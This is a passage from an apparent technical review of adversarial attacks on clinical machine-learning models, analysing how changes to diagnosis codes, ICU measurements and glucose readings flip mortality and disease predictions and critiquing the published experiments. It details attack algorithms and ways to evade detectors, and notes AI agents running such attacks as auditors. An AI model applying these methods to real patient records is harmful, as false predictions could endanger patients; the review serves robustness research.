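deviation = √( (x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ )

sensitivity = sum over numerical features of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / SDᵢ

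V is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and how each pair of features varies together. SDᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. Deviation, also known as the Mahalanobis distance, is large when a change is unusual relative to the spread of the data. Sensitivity is large when an attack changes measurements that normally vary little.

Binary columns cause problems for all four. The column for a code recorded at a share p of visits has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.46 for a code at 30% of visits and 0.032 for a code at one visit in 1,000. The table compares switching each of these codes with raising sodium by 10 mmol/L, assuming that sodium has a standard deviation of 5 mmol/L and that the columns are uncorrelated.

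| Measure | Sodium +10 mmol/L | Common code switched | Rare code switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity (L2) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation | 2.0 | 2.2 | 31.6 |
| Sensitivity | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Proximity and sparsity are norms, so they give every code the same weight. Sensitivity excludes codes, so an attack could replace every diagnosis in a record and still have a sensitivity score of 0.

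Deviation is the only one of the four measures that could catch the blood-gas edit, because V captures how pH, bicarbonate and PaCO2 vary together. With codes, though, it mostly measures rarity. In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues count a record as an outlier when its deviation exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of columns. For the 615 columns of RETAIN's format and a 5% significance level, the threshold is about 26, so switching the rare code is enough to make the record an outlier. The record would get the same score if a doctor had correctly added that diagnosis. Calculating deviation also requires the inverse of V. One-hot columns always sum to 1, so V has no inverse unless the researcher drops a column or adjusts the matrix.

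Sparsity can also mislead when an attack puts fractions in categorical columns. In *TabAttackBench*, most attacks on neural networks changed 0–1% of the categorical columns in two datasets, while PGD changed about half. *TabAttackBench* suggests that PGD's projection lets it move between categories. PGD's random start is a simpler explanation, because adding random noise to a column of 0s and then resetting the negative values to 0 leaves about half of the entries slightly above 0. If that is what happened, many of the changes included in the sparsity score were meaningless fractions.

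### Does the combination occur in real records?

A more direct test of resemblance asks how often the altered values occur alongside the rest of the record. Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, built such a test into an attack on models that predict hospital deaths from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Their plausibility score multiplies one probability for each feature that the attack may change:

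S(x′) = product of P( value of the feature | all other values in the record )

The attack may produce only records that score above a threshold, which Sardar and colleagues set at the first percentile of genuine records' scores, so about 1% of genuine records fail. In a database of 430,000 admissions, that would be about 4,300 records, mostly from patients with uncommon diseases or uncommon combinations of common ones.

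A count of zero can mean that a combination is rare or that it is impossible, and the test can't tell which. Suppose a hospital's data include 500 men, none with breast cancer and none with ovarian cancer. To avoid probabilities of exactly zero, the test adds a small number to each count. If it adds 1, both diagnoses get a probability of 1/502, or about 0.2%. But men do get breast cancer, while ovarian cancer in a patient recorded as male is nearly always an error. Limiting an attack to records that pass the test would therefore hide a model's weaknesses on rare patients, and an alarm based on the test would go off most often for those same patients.

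Other co-occurrence statistics have the same weakness. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses relative risk, which is how often a code appears in admissions with a given drug divided by how often it appears in admissions without it. Suppose 4 of 10,000 admissions involve the drug, and the code appears in 2 of those 4 and in 100 of the other 9,996. The relative risk is about 0.5 / 0.01, or 50. If one of the two codes was a clerical error, the true figure is about 25. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic can be unreliable for drugs with very few cases.

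A record can also pass a co-occurrence test with changes that would fail other standards. Sardar and colleagues restrict their attack to features that they consider unimportant for the prediction, which in MIMIC-IV include ethnicity and type of insurance. An altered record can pass because its new ethnicity is common among similar patients, although an attack that treated ethnicity as fixed would not have changed it. In these experiments, a high plausibility score is therefore weak evidence that the diagnoses and laboratory values make clinical sense together.

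### The published MedAttacker example

The MedAttacker paper includes a worked example in enough detail to check against these standards. The patient has 23 code entries across six visits, and the model correctly predicts heart failure with a score of 0.70. MedAttacker replaces three codes with others from the same category, and the score falls to 0.33.

| Visit | Original code | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
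| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
| 5 | 724.2, low back pain | 723.8, other disorders of the neck region |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, other chronic bronchitis |

Replacing three of the 23 entries is a small change overall, but it removes everything originally recorded at visit 5. All three replacements are valid ICD-9 codes.

The alcohol substitution conflicts with the visits that follow. It puts the patient's alcohol dependence in remission at visit 2, while visits 3 and 4 still list 305.00 (alcohol abuse). Relapse is common, but ICD-9 classes 305.00 as nondependent abuse and has separate codes for active dependence. The substitution also interrupts a pattern in the original record, where visits 2, 3 and 4 all list alcohol abuse, tobacco use, muscle breakdown and chest pain, which suggests one continuing problem or a list copied forward.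 A coder could have made the same mistake in a genuine record, so the altered history is suspicious but not impossible.

The second substitution moves the patient's pain from the lower back to the neck. Nothing else in the record contradicts this, since someone with back pain at visit 1 can have neck trouble by visit 5. A clinician who saw only the record would probably accept it, but the doctor who examined the patient would know it was false. The third substitution keeps most of the original meaning, because chronic bronchitis is a common form of chronic airway obstruction. It also fits the record, since this patient uses tobacco and had bronchitis at visit 2.

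Ye and colleagues argue that choosing replacements from the same category ensures that the altered record "still looks reasonable by humans", but they report no test with clinicians. Their rule compares each new code only with the code it replaces, so it can't detect the conflict over alcohol. They also describe all three original codes as closely related to heart failure, which is fair for alcohol abuse and chronic lung disease, but low back pain is not a recognised sign of heart failure. If replacing the back pain code helped to lower the score, the model was relying on a pattern with little medical basis, which would be a fault even if the altered record looks plausible.

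### What clinicians have judged

No published study appears to have asked clinicians to judge records whose codes or laboratory values an adversarial attack had altered. In the closest experiment that used an actual attack, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*) targeted a neural network that classifies heart rhythms from heart tracings. Standard PGD added square-edged artefacts that a heart can't produce, so they developed a version that smooths the change over neighbouring points in time. The smoothed attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the tracings it had classified correctly.

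Two specialists then judged whether an original tracing and its smoothed alteration showed the same class of rhythm, and agreed on average that they did for 246.5 of 250 pairs. Asked to pick out the altered tracing in each of 100 pairs, they were right 95% of the time for standard PGD and 62% for the smoothed attack. Han and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the smoothed tracings as indistinguishable from real ones. One of the specialists, an expert in the heart's electrical activity, was right about 65% of the smoothed pairs, and someone guessing would do that well on 100 pairs only about 0.2% of the time. Their agreement on rhythm class is stronger evidence, because it shows that the true diagnosis almost always stayed the same. But a tracing is a continuous signal, so the experiment doesn't show how clinicians would react to a changed code.

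*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested whole patient charts, although these were generated from scratch, not altered. Ten physicians each reviewed the same ten charts, some real and some synthetic, and told them apart with 53% accuracy, no better than chance. The paper distinguishes a plausible individual chart from a set of charts that matches a real population, which is the same distinction as between a record that a clinician accepts and one that resembles the data. The result also suggests that a clinician's acceptance may be easy to get. Physicians who can't recognise an entirely synthetic chart may not notice one false code in a real one, unless they know to look for it.

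In a direct test, several clinicians would compare original records with their attacked versions. As in the heart-tracing study, they would judge which record in each pair was altered and whether the two still describe a patient with the same condition.

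## How are continuous measurements attacked?

An attacker must choose which measurements to change, at which hours, and by how much. Sun and colleagues, who were the first to attack a recurrent network that reads intensive-care measurements, wanted to change as few values as possible, because clinicians could not learn which entries to double-check from an attack that shifted every value slightly. They also worried that many simultaneous changes would make the record indicate a new disease, as when an attack adds both hypertension and heart failure to the record of someone who had neither.

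### An attack that prefers few changes

The model gives each record a score for "survives" and a score for "dies", and predicts whichever is higher. For a patient whom it correctly expects to survive, the attack minimises:

max( score for survives − score for dies, 0 ) + λ × ‖X′ − X‖₁

X is the original grid of measurements and hours, and X′ is the altered one. The first term measures how far the correct prediction is ahead. It reaches 0 when the prediction is about to flip, so going further does not help the attack. The second term is the L1 norm of the change, and λ sets its weight.

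An L1 penalty favours few changes because a unit of change adds the same amount to the penalty wherever the attack puts it. Suppose the lead is 1.0, and that each unit of change cuts it by 5 in creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) but only by 1 in lactate. The attack that erases the lead with the smallest L1 penalty changes creatinine by 0.2 and leaves lactate alone. Under L2, the attack with the smallest penalty changes creatinine by 0.19 and lactate by 0.04, because a very small change to a second entry adds almost nothing to the penalty.

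Sun and colleagues solve the problem by iterative soft thresholding. Each round takes a gradient step, then shrinks every change towards 0 by λ:

new change = sign(change) × max( |change| − λ, 0 )

With λ = 0.02, a change of +0.050 to creatinine shrinks to +0.030, while changes of −0.015 to lactate and +0.004 to heart rate shrink to 0. Only entries with steep slopes build up changes large enough to remain after the shrinkage, and the loop stops as soon as the prediction flips. The paper gives the formula only for positive changes, but its results include decreases, so the attack must have used a two-sided version like this one.

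Different values of λ produce different altered records for the same patient. Sun and colleagues keep the one with the lowest score on a measure of their own:

D = √( (largest change)² + 2 × (share of entries changed)² )

The factor of 2 was meant to favour few changes, but it has little effect at realistic values. A largest change of 0.15 and a share of 0.03 give D = 0.156. Halving the share lowers D only to 0.151, whereas halving the largest change lowers it to 0.086. The final choice therefore depends mostly on the size of the changes, not their number.

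### From "survives" to "dies"

The experiment used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, 11.1% of them from patients who died. Each record holds six vital signs and 13 laboratory values for each of 48 hours, or 912 entries. The model was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes the hours in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. Sun and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of deaths and survivals, and it reached an AUC of 0.909. Only 41% of the patients it predicted would die did die, but the attack started only from correct predictions.

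Changing about 3% of the entries (27 of 912), each by at most 0.15 of the scaled range, flipped the prediction to death for more than half of the survivors. The paper's conclusion states this result for patients in general, but the experiment showed it only for survivors.

A difference of 0.15 can be quite small in clinical units. Before scaling, Sun and colleagues removed every value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third, so the scaled range spans at most four interquartile ranges. If the quartiles for sodium are 136 and 141 mmol/L, the limits are 128.5 and 148.5 mmol/L, and 0.15 of that 20 mmol/L range is 3 mmol/L. Two samples from a stable patient could differ by that much.

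Sun and colleagues conclude that small errors in a few measurements can seriously undermine a mortality prediction. The attack shows that a harmful combination of small errors exists for most survivors. But all 27 changes were selected to push the prediction in the same direction, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often accidental errors would do so.

### Which measurements, and at which hours?

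To find weak points across all patients, Sun and colleagues give each measurement at each hour a susceptibility score:

susceptibility = largest change in any patient × share of patients in whom the attack changed it

If the attack changed sodium at hour 48 in 20% of patients, and by 0.3 at most, the score is 0.06. Adding up the 48 hours gives one score per measurement. These are the five highest in each direction:

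| Rank | "Survives" to "dies" | Score | "Dies" to "survives" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | PaCO2 | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH | 0.54 |

The margins on the "survives" to "dies" scores are 0.12 to 0.15, so the order of those five means little. One patient with an unusually large change can also double the score. Lactate ranks third for hiding a coming death but only sixteenth of 19 for causing a false alarm, so a hospital would need a separate list for each kind of error. No clinical rules constrained the attack, so it could change PaCO2, bicarbonate and pH independently, although the acid-base formula links them.

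The score doesn't reflect whether the attack raised or lowered a measurement, which can be the most informative part. In one patient who survived, the attack lowered creatinine and the model then predicted death. A fall in creatinine is usually a sign of improvement, but very low values can reflect muscle loss, so the model may have learned something real or it may have a flaw. *Vital Trace* (2026) describes a test that could help distinguish the two. It makes changes that a clinician would call recovery, such as lowering a high creatinine towards 80% of the patient's baseline or raising an oxygen saturation from below 92% to 95%, and counts how often the predicted risk falls.

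Most of the changes fell in the last few hours before the prediction, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the way an LSTM gradually forgets earlier inputs. Respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were exceptions, with weak points at earlier hours. In the two patients the paper examines closely, overestimating sodium between hours 38 and 44 pushed the prediction towards survival, but overestimating it at hour 48 pushed the prediction towards death. A model that responds to whether sodium is rising or falling, as well as to its level, would behave this way.

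Changing a prediction from "dies" to "survives", which would hide a dying patient, took larger changes to the measurements than the reverse. Wang and colleagues found the same in the RADAR paper, using data that Sun and colleagues had prepared. They attributed the difference to the rarity of deaths in the data, which makes a model confident when it does predict one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues trained on balanced data and still saw the difference. Perhaps a dying patient has several abnormal results that the attack must correct, while a single alarming result can be enough to make a survivor look endangered, but neither study tests this.

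### Staying closer to the original record

Wang and colleagues wanted altered records that a detector would be less likely to notice, so they added a third term to the attack:

lead of the correct prediction + α × ‖X′ − X‖ − β × N(X | X′, I)

N is the height of a bell curve centred on the altered record, measured at the original one. Wang and colleagues say that this term forces altered records to follow the same distribution as clean ones. But no other patient's record appears in the formula. Because the curve has the same width in every direction, its height depends only on the L2 distance between the two versions:

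N(X | X′, I) = constant × exp( −½ ‖X − X′‖₂² )

The enhanced attack penalises distance twice, once with the L1 or L-infinity norm and again through the L2 norm. For 912 entries the constant is about 10⁻³⁶⁴, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the software presumably drops it or works with the logarithm.

Wang and colleagues compared the attacks using the records whose predictions flipped. KL divergence, in the last column, measures how much the altered records as a group differ from the clean ones.

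| Attack | L1 | L-infinity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance penalty | 3.672 | 0.427 | 6.521 |
| L1 penalty | 0.815 | 0.138 | 0.736 |
| L1 penalty, enhanced | 0.524 | 0.129 | 0.811 |
| L-infinity penalty | 0.920 | 0.131 | 0.817 |
| L-infinity penalty, enhanced | 0.792 | 0.119 | 0.735 |

The extra term reduced the total change by 36% with the L1 penalty and by 14% with the L-infinity penalty. But with L1 the KL divergence rose, although the term was meant to lower it. Some of the improvement may come simply from penalising distance more, since a larger α would also shrink the changes and the ordinary attacks in the comparison all use an α of 1. When Wang and colleagues compared attacks at equal perturbation sizes, the enhanced versions succeeded more often and evaded their detector more often.

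In *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) look for weak patterns over time instead of single weak entries. Their attack, TSAttack, uses the temporal structure of MIMIC-III records to search more efficiently, and they propose using the resulting patterns to guide patient monitoring. Patterns suit this purpose because a nurse can watch for a run of readings more easily than check one cell in a grid of 912.

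### What does a changed entry stand for?

Most of the laboratory entries in that grid are probably filled in rather than measured. Sun and colleagues fill gaps with the patient's own average. If a patient's sodium is tested only twice in 48 hours, at 132 mmol/L in hour 6 and 138 in hour 30, the other 46 hours all hold 135. An attack that raises sodium at hour 48 therefore changes one of these averages, not a laboratory result.

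A real error has a different effect. If the laboratory reports 144 at hour 30 instead of 138, that entry rises by 6, the average rises to 138, and the 46 fillers each rise by 3. This one wrong result changes 47 entries, more than the 27 in a typical attack, so it can look like a dense attack. A change to only a few entries in the grid, meanwhile, may require many false results in the hospital or be impossible to produce there.

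This also affects the susceptibility scores. The six highest-scoring measurements in each direction are all laboratory values, which hospitals measure much less often than vital signs. Sun and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide when to repeat a test, but a high score for sodium at hour 48 may mostly reflect the effect of editing a filled-in value.

The model may even treat an edited filler as a new test, because the edit breaks a flat line that otherwise only real results interrupt. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, warns that temporal models may learn the pattern of testing instead of the disease. A missingness mask marks which values are fillers and which are real results. The MIMIC-IV mortality model in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) has a flag of this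 kind for each vital sign. If an attack changed a filler but left its flag at 0, meaning "not measured", the record would contradict itself.

Hourly averaging merges several vital-sign readings into one value, so different changes to the readings can give the model the same input. If a monitor stores four heart rates in an hour, an attacker can raise the average by 5 beats per minute by adding 20 to one reading or 5 to each. The first change might look like a loose sensor and the second like a slightly faster pulse.

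The percentages are harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues pad shorter records, filling the missing hours at the start with a placeholder. The median record covers 32 hours. In a record of that length, 27 changes are 3% of all entries, including padding, but 4.4% of the 608 entries that describe the patient. The placeholder could also distort the scale, because the paper describes scaling the data after padding, using the minimum and maximum across all hours. The paper doesn't give the placeholder's value. If it was 0 and the calculation included it, the sodium range would run from 0 to 148.5, and a change of 0.15 would be 22 mmol/L instead of 3.

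Removing outliers can erase the signs of severe illness. Suppose the quartiles for lactate are 1.2 and 2.4 mmol/L, which puts the upper limit at 4.2. If a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 9, the software discards the 9 and carries the 2 forward. It would do the same with a false 9 entered by an attacker. An attack on the finished grid skips this step, so its results may not reflect what someone with access to the original record could achieve.

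### Attacks on live readings

Continuous glucose monitors take a reading about every five minutes, which avoids much of the problem with filled-in values. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) attacked an LSTM that forecasts glucose for 12 people with type 1 diabetes, extending a case study from *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024). The attack raises recent readings so that the model forecasts high glucose for a patient whose glucose is normal, which could lead to an overdose of insulin. It uses URET, a toolkit that searches through permitted alterations without using gradients. Altered readings must lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL when the patient is fasting and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal.

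Attack success rates varied widely between patients, ranging in one group of six from 67.4% to 100% for fasting readings and from 44.2% to 97.9% after meals. But a good model should forecast high glucose when the latest reading is 250, so these figures mainly measure how well a false reading works. Sun and colleagues instead looked for small changes that should not have affected the model's output.

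Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, extended the approach to intensive-care models that predict death and sepsis, altering one measurement in each. Their limits are in clinical units, so they are easy to check, and some are hard to justify. Their FGSM attack can change glucose by at most 20 mg/dL, so it can raise a fasting reading of 90 only to 110, below the 125 that an altered reading must reach. For the model that predicts death, they set pacemaker rates between 150 and 200 beats per minute and call this plausible, although the highest rate in the data is 130. A rule that rejected any rate above 130 would catch every such attack. The heart-rate range in the sepsis data, 120 to 140, is much more plausible for a very sick patient.

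Much of the recent work on attacking time series comes from outside medicine. The first attacks on forecasting models reused FGSM and its multi-step version with a different loss, according to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026). *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) found that standard attacks leave visible artefacts in a series, and added a penalty that makes the changes look more natural. Changing fewer time steps doesn't necessarily make an attack harder to detect. When *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) limited the changes to 40% of the time steps in energy data, each change had to be larger, and a detector caught slightly more of the attacks. Sun and colleagues saw the same trade-off in patients' records, where the largest change grew as the number of changed entries fell.

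Some of these methods would need adapting for hospital data. *Fre-CW* (2025) adds frequency analysis to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Standard frequency analysis needs evenly spaced readings, which blood tests don't provide. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes another method, which misleads forecasters built on language models by querying them, without using gradients.

The simpler attacks no longer require a specialist. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave AI agents a trained model, patient data and a written specification, but no working code. Some of the models predicted death in intensive care from MIMIC-IV data. Among other tests, the agents had to run FGSM, using a substitute model to estimate the gradients, and a black-box attack that changes a record step by step until the prediction flips. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed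 all 18 of its runs for a total of $12, and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 for $8, while GPT-4o completed 11. The scoring checked whether the agents calculated the robustness figures correctly, not whether the altered records could describe real patients.

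## How are diagnosis and drug codes attacked?

The main difficulty in attacking codes is finding the few changes that flip the prediction. A record of 40 visits, with 4,130 possible codes per visit, has 165,200 entries that an attacker could switch. White-box attacks use the model's gradients to narrow the search, while black-box attacks have to try changes and watch the output.

### Saliency and attention

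LAVA, the white-box attack from *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, ranks codes by combining a saliency map with the model's attention. The saliency map estimates how much the output would change if a given code at a given visit changed. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survey, traces the map to the Jacobian-based saliency map attack on images. Attention weights, which some models calculate for each patient, control how much each visit counts. RETAIN, for example, weights the visits and then the codes within them, and clinicians can read these weights as an explanation of the prediction.

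Switching a code in a visit with a high weight tends to change the prediction more, but a clinician who consults the explanation would look at that visit first. An attack such as LAVA, which aims for both few changes and a low chance of detection, has to balance these goals.

LAVA cut the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of attention-based models from 0.5 to 0.08. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. A model that guesses at random gets an AUPR about equal to the disease's frequency. If 10% of patients develop heart failure, guessing scores about 0.1, so 0.5 is well above guessing and 0.08 is slightly below it.

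*Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Watson and Al Moubayed) misreports this result as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop heart failure, and a model flags 100 patients, 50 of them correctly. Its precision and recall are both 50%, but it is wrong about only 100 patients, so its accuracy is 90%. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the original model was no better than guessing at yes/no predictions, and 8% would mean that it was wrong about nearly every patient after LAVA's attack.

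Watson and Al Moubayed also ran LAVA against RETAIN. The model's accuracy fell from 81% to 43% when predicting deaths in MIMIC-III and from 73% to 44% when predicting hypertension in the Henan-Renmin dataset. They call these falls similar to the published one, but the published fall was in AUPR, not accuracy. The 81% is also hard to interpret, because a model that always predicted survival would be right for 88.5% of a representative sample of adult MIMIC-III admissions. The Henan-Renmin records contain 62 features from examinations and clinical tests, so the hypertension result is weaker evidence about attacks on diagnosis codes.

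### Shortlist by gradient, then test

The gradient-shortlist attack in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* borrows from orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method. That method rebuilds a signal from a few components, and at each step picks the component that best matches whatever remains unexplained. Applied to a health record, each round goes as follows:

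1. Calculate the slope of the wrong outcome's score for every code at every visit.
2. Shortlist the 2 to 10 entries with the steepest slopes.
3. Switch each shortlisted entry in turn and read the model's actual score.
4. Keep the best switch and start again from the altered record.

The shortlist does not account for the sign of the slope, so it can include a code whose addition would strengthen the correct prediction. The test in step 3 rejects such a code, but both codes on a shortlist of two could be of this kind. This may partly explain why lengthening the shortlist from 2 to 10 lowered the average number of changes from 2.06 to 1.82.

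Two variants of the attack show how much the gradient and testing each candidate contribute. The first chose candidates at random instead of using the gradient to shortlist them, and it flipped only 10% to 25% of predictions within a minute. The second used the gradient shortlist but picked from it at random without testing. It flipped 97% of predictions, compared with 98% for the full attack, but needed more changes, between 2.38 and 2.91 on average. So the gradient accounts for most of the success, and testing mainly reduces the number of changes needed.

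The full attack repeats its rounds for every subset of the switches it has already made, so that it can drop an early switch that no longer helps. The number of subsets doubles with each switch, from 32 after five switches to 1,024 after ten. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) replaces this step with a multi-armed bandit method, which treats each shortlisted feature as a slot machine whose unknown payoff is how far changing the feature moves the prediction. The attack picks the feature with the highest sum of its average effect so far and a bonus for features it has seldom tried. It recalculates the gradient after a number of rounds equal to a third of the budget.

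Bao and colleagues report that this attack, FEAT, takes between a tenth and a third of the computation its competitors use. They also prove a limit on how much worse its choices can be than the best ones. However, the slot-machine method needs stable payoffs, and changing one code can alter the effect of changing the next. They acknowledge that they have no proof that the payoffs stay stable, and rely on experiments in which the payoffs of the shortlisted features stayed roughly steady for a few rounds.

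### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search can miss pairs of codes that matter only together. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* examines how weak the resulting attack can be. It defines g(S) as the highest score for the wrong outcome that an attacker can reach using any of the code changes in a set S, where the unaltered record scores 0. Enlarging S never lowers g, because the attacker can leave the extra changes unused.

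The function g is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that a switch never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it. In that case, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of switches. Where returns don't always diminish, the guarantee depends on the submodularity ratio γ:

γ = smallest value of (sum of the gains from each switch alone) / (gain from all of them together)

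guaranteed share of the best score = 1 − e^(−γ), for γ up to 1

The minimum runs over all groups of switches up to a chosen size, and over all sets of switches the attacker might already have made. These invented pairs show what the guarantee would be if each pair had the lowest ratio in its model:

| Pair of codes | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from both | Ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
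| Overlapping, such as two codes for one disease | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 63% |
| Reinforcing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Effective only together | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

A single pair like the last one removes the guarantee for the whole model, even if greedy search works well on nearly every patient.

The guarantee also applies only to the score, not to whether the prediction flips. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the best five switches would raise the score to 0.9. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of that, or 0.57, which flips the prediction. If the best five switches would reach only 0.7, the guaranteed score is 0.44, so greedy search may fail even though a successful attack exists.

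A defender can use the same arithmetic to show that a prediction is safe. If greedy search with five switches reaches only 0.25 and the 63% guarantee holds, no set of five can exceed 0.25 / 0.63, or about 0.40, so the prediction is safe against five switches. Bao, Han and colleagues study this kind of certification in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*. Exact certification is NP-hard.

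Nobody can calculate γ by checking every group of codes, so the attackability paper derives a lower limit from how sharply the model's score curves between records. Its theorem gives a positive limit whenever the score curves downwards in every direction. This condition doesn't seem to be enough for codes. Take a model with two absent codes, a and b:

score = 0.1(a + b) − (a − b)² − 0.01(a² + b²)

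This score curves downwards in every direction, and the theorem's formula gives a γ of at least 0.005. But the true γ is 0, because neither code raises the score alone. Adding just one lowers it from 0 to −0.91, while adding both raises it to 0.18. The theorem adapts a result about problems where a step can be any size, but a diagnosis code can only be absent or present. With continuous inputs the problem would disappear, because raising a by 0.05 and leaving b unchanged improves the score slightly.

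The health-record experiment doesn't test the guarantee either, because full greedy search flipped every prediction in its first round. In that round it tries every switch, so it always finds the best one.

### What "attackable" measures

The paper concludes that smoother, better-behaved models are easier to attack. This conclusion comes from comparing three versions of the LSTM trained to predict heart failure. The first was standard, and the second had only positive parameters, which guarantees diminishing returns. In the third, random positive values replaced every parameter below −1, which made the model's response less smooth.

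| Model | AUC | Average changes, gradient shortlist | Average changes, full greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.910 | 1.82–2.06 | 1.00 |
| Positive parameters | 0.894 | 1.44–1.64 | 1.00 |
| Randomised parameters | 0.895 | 2.96–3.06 | 1.00 |

The gradient-shortlist attack needed about twice as many changes against the randomised model as against the positive one, but full greedy search needed only one change against each of the three models. Each model was therefore vulnerable to a single change for essentially every patient, and "attackability" here describes how quickly a gradient leads the attacker to that change. Choosing the randomised model for its safety would protect a hospital only from attackers who use the faster gradient shortlist instead of a full search.

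When the attack succeeds by changing a single code, the model isn't always at fault. The attack could add any code at any visit, including one for a disease of the heart muscle, and a good model should predict a higher risk of heart failure when that code appears.

The paper also looked for codes that work against many patients at once. The attack on the positive-parameter model selected seven. When sensitivity was measured by changing one code at a time, five of the seven ranked in the top half of all codes and three in the top 12%. Seven codes picked at random would include at least five from the top half 23% of the time and at least three from the top 12% about 4% of the time, so the evidence linking sensitive codes to useful ones is at best suggestive.

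### MedAttacker, step by step

MedAttacker sends altered records to the model and reads the score it returns, so it needs no gradients. Ye and colleagues combine this with reinforcement learning, in which a program makes random choices and gradually favours those that earned high rewards.

Suppose a model correctly predicts heart failure for a patient with three visits and gives a score of 0.70. MedAttacker first chooses which visit to attack. It adds the visits to the model's input one at a time and measures how much each raises the score. If the score is 0.10 with no visits, then 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70 as the visits are added, the contributions are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. MedAttacker divides each contribution by their total to get starting probabilities of 17%, 50% and 33%, then uses these to pick a visit at random.

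Suppose MedAttacker draws the second visit, which has two codes. Deleting only the first code from the full record lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.55, and deleting only the second lowers it to 0.65. MedAttacker then draws one of the two codes at random, with probabilities of 75% and 25%, in proportion to the drops of 0.15 and 0.05.

The attack then collects at most ten substitutes, chosen at random from the same diagnostic category, and tries each one. If three substitutes give scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.66, it keeps the one that gives 0.58. The paper's formula picks the substitute that raises the score most, which is right only for patients who the model predicts will stay healthy. For a patient whose heart failure the model correctly predicts, the attack has to pick the substitute that lowers the score most, as it evidently did in the published example, where the score fell.

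MedAttacker uses the fall of 0.12 as a reward, which raises the probability of drawing that visit and that code again. It also credits each choice with the rewards that followed, reduced by 5% per step. Over many attempts, it can learn that a code with a modest effect alone makes a larger effect possible later.

The learning can also correct a weakness in the starting odds. A visit's contribution depends only on the visits before it, but the target model uses the whole history. If a doctor first records atrial fibrillation at the second visit and repeats it at the third, the diagnosis's contribution is attributed to the second visit. Replacing the code there may barely change the model's prediction, because the third visit still contains it.

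The reinforcement-learning attack takes many queries. Ye and colleagues set a parameter to 500 without defining it. If it is the number of attempts per patient, five changes with ten substitutes each would take up to 25,000 queries. A greedy search that tests every permitted substitution before each of the five changes would take about 4,250, since 20 visits contain about 85 codes with ten substitutes each. None of the rival attacks in the study does this, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning beats this simpler method, which may also need fewer queries.

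### How often MedAttacker succeeded

The experiments used insurance claims for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, with 9,540 to 12,320 patients in each dataset, a quarter of whom had the disease. MedAttacker could make five changes among 20 visits, about half of an average patient's history. It attacked RETAIN, a recurrent network; SAnD, which uses the Transformer architecture; and HiTANet, which also uses the time between visits. PWWS, the strongest rival on average, is a text attack that ranks the words once and then replaces them in that order.

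| Success rate (%) | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAttacker on HiTANet | 23.1 | 21.9 | 26.8 |
| MedAttacker on RETAIN | 9.0 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| MedAttacker on SAnD | 3.5 | 12.9 | 4.4 |
| MedAttacker, average | 11.8 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| PWWS, average | 10.5 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Random changes, average | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Random changes almost never flipped a prediction, so it is important to choose the codes deliberately. Whether MedAttacker or PWWS chooses them makes much less difference. On kidney disease, the two methods differ by fewer than four patients per model out of 1,686, and PWWS did better in three of the nine pairings of model and dataset. MedAttacker makes random choices, but the paper reports only one figure for each pairing, with no margin of error.

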